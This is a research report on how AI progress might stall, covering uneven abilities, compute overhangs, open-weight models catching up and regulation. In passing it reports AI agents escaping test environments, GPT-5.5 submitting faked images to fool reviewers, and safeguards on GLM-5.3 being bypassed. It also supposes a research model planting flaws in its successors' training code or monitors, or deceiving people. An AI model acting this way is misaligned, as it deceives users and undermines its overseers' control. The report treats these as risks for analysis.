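Everyday users would see little sign of this uneven progress. Chatbots' essays and advice could barely change for years while the same models became far better at breaking into computer systems.

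## Stalls that stop some abilities and not others

Indexes and time horizons express AI capability as one number, but a model has many abilities, and developers improve each with a different mix of inputs. A shortage of one input can therefore hold back some abilities while others keep improving.

### What each ability depends on

Broad knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. A model learns about rare diseases or Portuguese tax law from text about them, and practice at mathematics won't teach it either subject. Skill at solving problems whose answers a computer can check depends more on practice and long thinking, which need compute.

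Long tasks depend on reliability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

H is the 50% time horizon, which had reached 27 hours for the best public models by November 2026. By this formula, such a model would succeed 80% of the time on 8.7-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes what the best models can sometimes do, which is very different from what an employer could leave them to do unsupervised.

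Judgement, such as choosing a research question or recognising a good design, depends on feedback from experienced people. Their time is expensive, and the right answer may take months to become clear.

Training AI to do physical work depends on robot data, meaning records of what a robot sensed, how it moved and what happened next. The web has plenty of video of people working, but it doesn't record how hard their hands are pressing. Robots also have to practise in real time. One robot takes a week to make 10,000 one-minute attempts, while a data centre can run 10,000 software attempts at once. Simulators are faster, but a robot trained in one may fail when real cloth or friction behaves differently.

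These are rough judgements about which stall would slow each ability most:

| Ability | Depends most on | Most affected by |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | Human text | Data wall |
| Checkable problem-solving | Practice and long thinking | Compute wall |
| Long tasks | Reliability at every step | Compute wall |
| Judgement | Feedback from experienced people | Data wall or investment collapse |
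| Physical work | Robot data | Investment collapse |

The abilities also support one another. An agent with poor judgement will struggle on long tasks even if it rarely makes small mistakes, and models with better pretraining gain more from practice.

### Whether only checkable abilities still improve

Reinforcement learning works best with a verifier, so checkable abilities may be the only ones still improving. Epoch AI's findings give this some support. The three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

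In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, but did worse on tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

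But they were improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Even the trend on checkable tasks has a weakness, because METR estimates a task's length only from the times of people who completed it. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts as well would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

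The Remote Labor Index provides better evidence about work that a program can't score. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to a July 2026 article by 郑. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The score is the share of projects that pass.

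The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21% in the same comparison.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In July, the agents worked in pairs. One did the project, and the other acted as a demanding client who opened the files and sent back poor work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score to 14.6%.

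The index covers single commissions with a written brief. It doesn't test whether an agent can hold a job for a year, work out what a client really needs or do anything physical. It also measures something different from METR's time horizon. Zheng reports that in programming, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but that this doesn't hold across the index's wider range of work.

Even so, the rise is strong evidence against the idea that only checkable abilities improve. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI models as reviewers, the reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. Developers therefore had no accurate automatic grader for this work in July, though they could have trained on similar projects with imperfect graders.

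Other tests of real work show slower progress or a larger remaining gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two models averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam adds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied.

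Judgement and open-ended work therefore seem to lag behind checkable work, but they haven't stopped improving. It's less clear what would happen to them at a data wall, because all these gains came while developers had growing budgets and more chips and OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly again. Hard-to-check abilities might depend on those inputs more than coding does.

### Uneven abilities and their risks

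An AI system can be dangerous without being better than people at most things. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), includes two futures in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Security measures contain most of the harm in one future but struggle to in the other. GO-Science attributes the difference partly to how widely people use AI and who has access to it, but the AI's particular abilities would also matter.

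A data wall could produce models that are excellent at hacking but poor at sustained planning. Misuse would still increase, because people could do the planning. For example, a model that fails half the time at each of two steps in an attack might complete the attack alone only 23% of the time. If a person always got those two steps right, the success rate would rise to 92%.

Loss of control would be less likely to become permanent. Such a model might break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but it would struggle to stay hidden, get money and keep itself running for months. Its escapes would probably be clumsy enough to serve as warnings. Hacking is also easy to test, so developers should notice the ability developing, provided they don't assume from flat scores on other tests that nothing has changed.

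If reliability stopped improving instead, models could do very well on some attempts but fail on others. This would favour attackers, who can usually try again, over hospitals and power companies, which can't accept frequent failures. Safety tests could also miss dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, a tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one.

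Unreliability offers some protection against loss of control, because an unreliable model will probably fail somewhere in a plan with hundreds of steps, and people may notice. However, staff who often see harmless failures could learn to dismiss a serious one as another mistake. Accidents would also become more common if companies were impressed by these models' best results and gave them important work.

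A shortage of robot data could leave AI far better than people at thinking but still slow in the physical world. Such a system could design a weapon quickly, but someone would have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Governments could watch for purchases of those materials even if they couldn't monitor the design work. The system would also rely on people to repair its chips and supply its electricity, which would give them some control over it. That control would weaken if the system could pay people to help it or deceive them into helping, and it wouldn't stop the system from attacking through computer networks.

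The most worrying combination is probably strength at AI research and weakness elsewhere. Members of the public would gain little new ability to cause harm at first, since the best research models might never leave the company. Loss of control is the greater concern, because these models would write the training code for their successors and perhaps the software that monitors them. A model could introduce a flaw in either one without being good at politics or robotics.

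Outsiders would also see few warning signs, because even a tenfold change in how fast a company's researchers work might look like a twofold change from outside. Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for the company's overall progress to have doubled. Training compute also contributes to progress, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

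The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) gives METR's range for the overall speedup as about 1.3 to 3. Squaring the speedup makes the range for labour much wider.

### Whether narrow progress would spread

A research ability that began as narrow might not leave the rest of AI behind for long. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. For narrow capabilities, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration can be written as a sum:

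a + b > 1

The sum measures how much the rate of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The part that comes from existing methods is a, and b is the part that comes from more capable AI researchers. Broad capabilities speed up as well only if:

a + b + s > 1

Here s measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If s is zero, each doubling of efficiency improves these capabilities as much as the last, and if s is negative, each doubling improves them less than the one before.

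For example, suppose a + b is 1.2, so narrow progress is speeding up. The first doubling of efficiency adds 10 points to an index of broad capability, and each later doubling adds 80% as much as the one before. That makes s about −0.32, which lowers the sum to 0.88. The doublings can add at most 50 points in total (10 ÷ 0.2), however fast they arrive. AI research could therefore accelerate for years while broad capabilities approached a ceiling.

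Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if the data for improving broad capabilities runs short. They also describe how narrow progress could end after a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would only become twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running models faster, and less with new model designs.

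METR's results on judgement strengthen the case that progress would spread slowly. Models that can't design a useful evaluation will struggle to build the graders that other models need for open-ended work. The AI reviewers that overrated GPT-5.5's freelance projects also showed poor judgement.

By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that s is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. This is the best available evidence that progress spreads, but the index is based on benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. The index may therefore track narrow capabilities more closely than broad ones.

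A stronger argument is that narrow research could solve the shortage of text. Researchers can train a model on a fixed amount of text and score how well it predicts unseen text. If AI researchers found methods that needed only a hundredth as much text, the supply would last more than six years longer at the recent growth rate. Models' knowledge and writing would then improve along with their coding. Profits from narrow tools could also pay for expert feedback and robots, a slower route that Cunningham and colleagues include in their economic model.

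Narrow research is therefore more likely to end a stall in broad knowledge than one in judgement or physical work. Better algorithms could help a robot learn more from each attempt, but someone would still have to build the robots and let them practise. Progress in judgement is limited by how quickly people can tell good work from bad, and would stay limited until AI could be trusted to do the reviewing.

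## Which stalls would be followed by a sudden jump

A stall caused by a shortage of text could end abruptly. If researchers found a way for models to learn as much from a hundredth of the text, developers could immediately use it on all the chips they had bought during the stall, and models might make years of progress in a single training run. Researchers use the term "overhang" for unused inputs that would allow such a jump.

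### Meanings of overhang

People use the word "overhang" in different ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong post, reports that when friends were asked what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless because the amount of hardware needed depends on the algorithms. It prefers to say that an overhang exists if developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger.

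Overhang can also mean that the available chips could run many copies of a finished model. One reader of an AI Impacts article estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. If so, the training cluster could have run 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. This kind of overhang follows every large training run, with or without a stall. It grows with scale, because tripling both a model's parameters and its training text takes nine times the training compute but only about three times the compute per answer.

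LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies the term to cases where new algorithms use existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did. During a stall, researchers may also invent methods that nobody can yet try at full scale.

The idea came out of a debate about whether hardware or software would hold AI back. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered the software case in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and Sandberg summarises their argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they can run few copies and progress will be fairly gradual. If software is the limit, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea. The later they find it, the more copies they can run, so progress would be much more sudden after a late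 breakthrough than after an early one.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call this surplus a "computing overhang". They warn that AIs could spread across cheap hardware until they outnumber humans, and that they might think thousands or millions of times faster than people. Bostrom also discusses the possibility in *Superintelligence*.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, objects that developers would already be using any hardware that was cheap and helpful. AI companies do behave this way. At a data wall, they would put their chips into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and serving customers. The overhang would therefore be mostly chips that were already in use but could do something more valuable, and a developer would have to take them off other work to use them for a larger training run.

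### Catching up or merely resuming

Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), asks what would happen if a policy stopped developers from enlarging their training runs and then ended. In one simple model, progress catches up with the path it would have followed without the interruption. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a three-year stall delays every later ability by three years. The possibilities in between can be written as:

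lasting delay = (1 − f) × length of the stall

Here f is the share of the missed progress that developers recover soon after the stall ends. It is 1 if they catch up fully and 0 if they merely resume.

Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere in between, but doesn't know where. Progress may not fully catch up after a stall, because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Better models also lead to further progress by speeding up research, earning money for more compute, attracting talented staff and producing useful data. A stall weakens all of these effects.

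There are also reasons to expect some catch-up. Chips and algorithms can keep improving while the largest models stay the same size. Some of the most important past algorithms, such as the transformer, show their full advantage only in large runs, so similar methods could start to help as soon as larger runs became worthwhile.

OpenAI may already have gone through a small version of this in 2026, when its pretraining began to improve quickly after a long plateau. Capability indexes showed no matching change in trend, so a sharp improvement in pretraining doesn't always produce an equally sharp jump in what models can do.

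### Evidence from other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. Heninger looked for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, interrupted steady progress while an important input kept improving. An overhang would then show up as rapid growth back to the old trend.

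The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving during the war, and jet engines appeared in military aircraft, but they were hard for private buyers to get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people spent much money on these cars, so the delay might have been shorter for a more valuable technology.

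Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, showed no sign of an overhang. Although industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices had suddenly fallen. Heninger found no usable data on production costs.

A reader commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* suggested the US Navy as an example, because it built warships rapidly after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. Heninger checked and found a similar pattern for the US and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. The tonnage figures were unreliable, and the threat of war explains the shipbuilding better than stored-up technology does.

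Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare after a ban. Governments seldom lift bans suddenly and completely. Investors leave a banned field quickly, and skilled people who move to other careers are slow to return. A ban can also reduce demand for the field's main input. Record-breaking cars used hardly any of the world's jet engines, so engine makers didn't depend on them, but AI is one of the largest markets for advanced chips.

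Two other technologies did speed up sharply after a pause, but the pauses came from limits in the technologies themselves. Each generation of optical-fibre cable improved quickly and then reached its limits. Most new generations needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived later than the trend implied. Progress then caught up with the earlier trend. Particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when physicists found a better one.

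Heninger sets these cases aside because they aren't precedents for a government ban, but they fit a data wall better because it is also a limit inside the technology. When text runs short, researchers can keep looking for a solution, customers can keep paying for existing models, and the same companies can use the solution when it arrives. If the solution needs several changes at once, as the fourth generation of optical cable did, developers might see little benefit until the last change is in place.

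Two examples are too few to show how often this happens. Many of the graphs Heninger examined had pauses followed by growth at the old rate or slower. The search is therefore fairly good evidence against a large jump after a ban, but it doesn't settle whether one would follow a technical stall.

### Whether a jump is worse than steady progress

Nora Belrose argues in the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that sudden progress is much more dangerous than gradual progress. Safety researchers learn by testing a model and correcting the problems they find. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they have time to do this, and they can use well-tested older models to help check the new one. After a large jump, they have less time, and the older models may be too weak to help. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues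 goals its developers didn't intend, comes from such jumps.

On this view, a stall does little to prepare researchers for what follows. Belrose points out that safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study before GPT-3 in 2020, and considers most of their work from that time a failure. A stall that begins in the late 2020s is less worrying in this respect, because researchers would have very capable models to study, including ones that cheat on tasks or escape from test environments. But they still could not observe problems that appear only in stronger models.

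*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that people should not assume a pause's side effect, an overhang, outweighs its main effect, extra time. Chips, algorithms and skilled teams depend on demand from AI developers, so a pause would slow the growth of all three. Researchers also often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Large parts of an apparent overhang could therefore take nearly as long to use up as the same progress would have taken without a pause.

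The essay also compares how long researchers would have with increasingly capable models. Suppose the most dangerous stretch of progress would normally take two years, but an overhang shortens it to one. Researchers lose a year with the models from that stretch, but if the stall before it lasted three years, they also had three extra years with weaker models. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much of what they learned from the weaker models still applies. If the dangerous stretch would have taken only a year without the overhang, an overhang that takes a year to use up doesn't reduce their time with the more capable models.

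One commenter objects that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because other research would continue and companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. A data wall resembles that limited pause more than a complete halt, so the essay's point about falling demand for chips is weaker in that case.

Some people have argued for building AI as fast as possible to avoid an overhang, so that the strongest models always need most of the available hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their book on AI risk. They argue that even a model that needs a significant share of the world's compute could discover more efficient algorithms, after which the same hardware could run thousands of copies. They also note that Sam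 Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 and later rushed to build far more hardware. Those extra chips would make an overhang larger if training hit a data wall.

### What builds up during each stall

The size of a jump depends on what developers store up, how much of it loses value while they wait, and how quickly the obstacle disappears. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Stall | What builds up | What decays | How it ends | Likely jump |
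|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Chips, power and untested methods | Investors' confidence, if it lasts | Suddenly, if someone finds a new method | Large |
| Diminishing returns | Chips and methods, if spending continues | Investors' confidence | Usually gradually, as costs fall | Small, unless a new design appears |
| Electricity shortage | Chips waiting for power | The value of those chips | Site by site | Small |
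| Chip shortage | Money, sites and untested methods | Little | As new factories open | Small |
| Investment collapse | Ideas and cheap used chips | Chips, research teams and factory plans | Money can return quickly, but factories take years | Small at first |

The data wall is the clearest case of a stall that would be followed by a sudden jump. Suppose pretraining makes no progress for three years, while a developer's compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, the rate Edelman and Ho used for OpenAI. The developer then has 2.2³, or about 10.6, times as much compute when someone finds a way past the data wall.

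The growth rate could easily be different. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's whole stock of AI compute grew even faster in 2025, when it tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate. On the other hand, a long data wall could make investors more cautious. The last column uses the model by Whitfill and colleagues, with its original constants, to estimate what the stored compute alone would do to the time horizon:

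| Compute growth during the wall | Compute after three years | Effect on time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year | 2.7 times | 1.6 times as long |
| 2.2-fold a year | 10.6 times | 2.9 times as long |
| 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 times | 3.5 times as long |
| 3-fold a year | 27 times | 4.5 times as long |

With 10.6 times the compute, a 27-hour horizon would become about 79 hours. That is a large gain from a single training run, but ordinary progress would achieve it in about six months at the pace of late 2026, when the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The original constants may be too low for newer models. If the constant is about twice as large, as the faster trend could imply, the gain would equal nearly a year of progress at that pace.

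Algorithmic improvements left unused during the stall could add more to the jump than the chips. If efficiency also improved 2.8-fold a year and none of the gains helped until the stall ended, effective compute would rise about 230-fold. In the same model, the time horizon would become about 12 times as long. In practice, developers would apply many of those improvements during the stall, for example to run long reasoning with less compute. Only methods that depend on larger pretraining runs would go unused until the stall ended.

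Some estimates of stored progress are much higher. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that a three-year pause would leave developers able to train with 32,000 times as much effective compute. The figure assumes that chips become 64 times better, algorithms improve by the same factor, and budgets grow eightfold. But hardware improves only about 1.4-fold a year, or 2.7-fold over three years. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and budgets still grow eightfold, effective compute would increase about 480-fold, which is still more than two years of normal growth.

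Developers couldn't use all the computing power on the first day. They would have to move chips away from customers, who might be paying well for them, and many of those chips would be in scattered data centres built to answer requests. A training run much larger than any before could fail for ordinary engineering reasons, and a successful one might take up to nine months. The new model would then need reinforcement learning, which works better on a well-pretrained model and could improve it again. The jump would probably take months rather than days, although a method that worked in smaller runs could improve some models sooner.

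Once training finished, the developer could use the same chips to run many copies of the new model. If the model was good at AI research, those copies could look for further improvements. A large stock of chips would therefore matter after training as well as during it.

A stall caused by diminishing returns would usually end more gradually, as better chips and algorithms made each run cheaper and let developers afford larger ones. But a new design that learned much more from each unit of compute would end the stall suddenly, just as a new source of training signal would end a data wall. The latency wall, a limit set by the minimum time a very large training run takes, could also end suddenly if a new method let developers use more of their chips in one run.

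A chip shortage would leave much less room for a sudden jump. If it cut the growth of compute from 2.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year, developers would have 2.7 times as much compute after three years, and they would already be using all of it. They couldn't immediately spend their leftover money on the missing chips, because nobody would have made them. Growth would speed up as new factories opened.

If other governments suddenly lifted a chip embargo on one country, its developers could buy a large amount of compute within months, provided foreign suppliers had enough to sell. The developers might already have skilled staff, power and efficient algorithms, and factories elsewhere might have kept producing chips during the embargo. The new compute would help them catch up with the leading countries, but it wouldn't necessarily make the most advanced AI systems more capable.

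A sudden jump is more likely after an electricity shortage than after a chip shortage, but less likely than after a data wall. Some chips could pile up waiting for power, though buyers would probably cut their orders before the pile became very large. Most new power would also arrive one site at a time, unless regulators suddenly opened spare grid capacity to flexible data centres.

After an investment collapse, the existing chips would still be there, but they would be aging. Suppose compute had grown 2.2-fold in the year before the crash, and the amount added each year then fell by 80%. After three years, the stock would be only about 1.3 times as large as at the crash, before subtracting worn-out chips. Investors could return within months, but chipmakers would have cancelled factories and some researchers would have left the field. Even if someone used cheap old chips to find a better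 method during the slump, training with it at a record scale would require new hardware, which would take longer to arrive.

The stall most likely to end in a jump is therefore one in which companies keep buying chips although pretraining has stopped improving. Outsiders could use sales figures to estimate how much hardware was accumulating, but they could not estimate when someone would find the missing method. Sandberg argued that after years of disappointing progress, few governments or companies would have a strong incentive to keep up protections against such a late breakthrough.

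## Who would hold dangerous AI during a stall, and whether it could be regulated

A stall would also give weaker developers time to catch up with the leaders. Many of these weaker developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Abilities that a few companies control could then spread to anyone with enough chips to run the models.

### How far behind the followers are

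How long followers need to catch up depends on their lag and on how much the leaders slow down:

time to catch up = lag ÷ (1 − leaders' pace ÷ followers' pace)

Followers who are four months behind catch up in four months if the leaders stop completely, and in eight if the leaders continue at half the followers' pace. If a chip shortage slows everyone equally, the followers never catch up, and their lag in months grows. In Whitfill and colleagues' simplest case, progress becomes 3.8 times slower, so a gap that takes four months to cross today would take about 15.

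*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, uses METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

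These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because companies may have stronger models they haven't released. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions.

In cybersecurity the lag is slightly longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open-weight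 model matched the closed one about five months after the closed model's June release.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which had improved sharply in April.

Defenders can use this time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted users, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of tests.

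Fasano and colleagues work for one of Z.ai's competitors, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

### Which stalls would let them catch up

Followers have caught up on one kind of model as the leaders moved on to another. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, had nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 on SemiAnalysis's combination of four benchmarks. By then OpenAI had introduced reasoning models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models remain in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep making new tasks possible. During a stall, closed models would do so less often.

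A data wall would help followers most. Much of the training text is on the public web, so they could get close to the same limit as the leaders. They could also keep improving in the most dangerous fields without more text. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to training done after pretraining, on the same base model. Leaders would still have more chips for reinforcement learning, so they might keep an advantage in abilities that improve with practice. Diminishing returns would also narrow the gap, because the leaders' extra compute would improve their models less.

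At a compute wall, companies that already had chips and long-term supply contracts would keep more of their lead. But a chip shortage limits the training of new models more than the spread of finished ones. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the compute to serve them. But publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

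An investment collapse could widen or narrow access to dangerous AI. Leading developers would have to cut back, and followers could rent used chips cheaply. But companies that give their models away also need income, and some might stop publishing them.

Any AI model that spreads during a stall stays available afterwards. AISI stresses that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards.

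### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the main examples. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP together with a revenue threshold. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU's compute threshold and five times California's.

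A fixed compute threshold can fail because more ordinary models cross it as compute gets cheaper, or because dangerous models can stay below it as algorithms improve. A compute wall mostly solves the first problem, since few new developers could afford such large runs, but it only slows the second.

Better algorithms would take years to make the largest runs unnecessary. A server with eight H100 chips, running for nine months at 30% of full speed, performs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest runs that Nesov projected for 2026 use about 70,000 times as much. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take about ten years before the server could train an equally capable model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to less than three years. Small developers may gain more slowly, since some of the most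 important past methods worked best at large scale.

Longer reasoning can get around a threshold much sooner. In an example from Ord, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below both legal thresholds, performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. An attacker might need to pay for this extra compute only once. However, the gains from longer reasoning level off, so it can't make every small model perform like a frontier model.

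Ord therefore doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU can already designate a model based on its capabilities, but California's law doesn't allow this. Governments could also regulate the company instead of each model.

### Whether governments could still stop development

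Barnett considers a much stricter system, in which governments agree to ban training runs above a certain size. They would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit less effective. People could keep using existing models.

The system focuses on training because a finished model runs on so few chips that governments would struggle to control its use. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

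Barnett also rates how easily governments could recover from different failures. A country that refuses inspections could later accept them. Finding chips that have spread to unknown owners would be difficult, and taking back a published algorithm or a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

By this standard, a compute wall preserves the most options, because fewer new chips appear and they come from a few factories. At a data wall, companies keep buying chips while researchers look for methods that could also reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. An investment collapse could scatter chips among many buyers, which would make them harder to track and new rules harder to enforce. It would also leave AI companies with less money for lobbying, so those rules might be easier to pass.

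The plan's main weakness is its assumption that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. Anthropic's models were already speeding up AI research in 2026. If models like these meet that definition, governments would have to monitor how people use them, even if nobody trained anything larger.

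### Whether anyone would use the extra time

If a stall doubles the time before a dangerous ability arrives but annual safety budgets fall by 60%, those budgets will fund 20% less safety work in total before it arrives. In both of GO-Science's slow-progress scenarios, investment cuts hold back safety research.

A company short of money would probably cut its safety team before the products that earn revenue. Government institutes depend less on investors and could hire some of the people laid off. Cheap chips would also help safety research, as would capable open-weight models, since some of that research requires direct access to a model's weights.

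Politicians might also lose interest in catastrophic risks while continuing to regulate AI in schools and hospitals. GO-Science warns that slow progress could leave institutions more "surprised" by a later breakthrough, but in its Slow Burn future, public opposition to AI remains strong and populist parties campaign against it.

Outsiders could also mistake a pause in product releases for a stall in research. Ord notes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market. A company could use long reasoning to train better models internally without the public knowing. Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them.

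An American bust would change the rivalry with China. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 pushes developers towards cheaper products and industrial construction, where China's energy supply and factories give it an advantage. GO-Science thinks this could make China more likely to overtake the US. The American government might then subsidise its own developers and resist any limits on them.

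Slower progress could also make an agreement easier to reach, because each side would lose less by waiting. Barnett points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a slowdown would also make an agreement seem less urgent, and a war over Taiwan could both cause the stall and end negotiations.

### Official scenarios of a slowdown

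Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, describe two futures in which AI progress stalls or slows. The table compares them with those from GO-Science:

| Scenario | Main assumptions | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, Progress Stalls | Current methods hit fundamental limits soon after 2025, or investment falls sharply | About as capable as in 2025, with software tasks of 4 hours |
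| Hobbs and colleagues, Progress Slows | Easy improvements run out, and each doubling of task length takes 30% longer | Software tasks of 2 days |
| GO-Science, Slow Burn | Compute, data and current designs limit progress after 2028 | Better than experts at software and hacking, weaker at open-ended work |
| GO-Science, Open Frontier | Conflict disrupts chip supplies after 2028 | Similar abilities, but open-weight models are much closer to the best |

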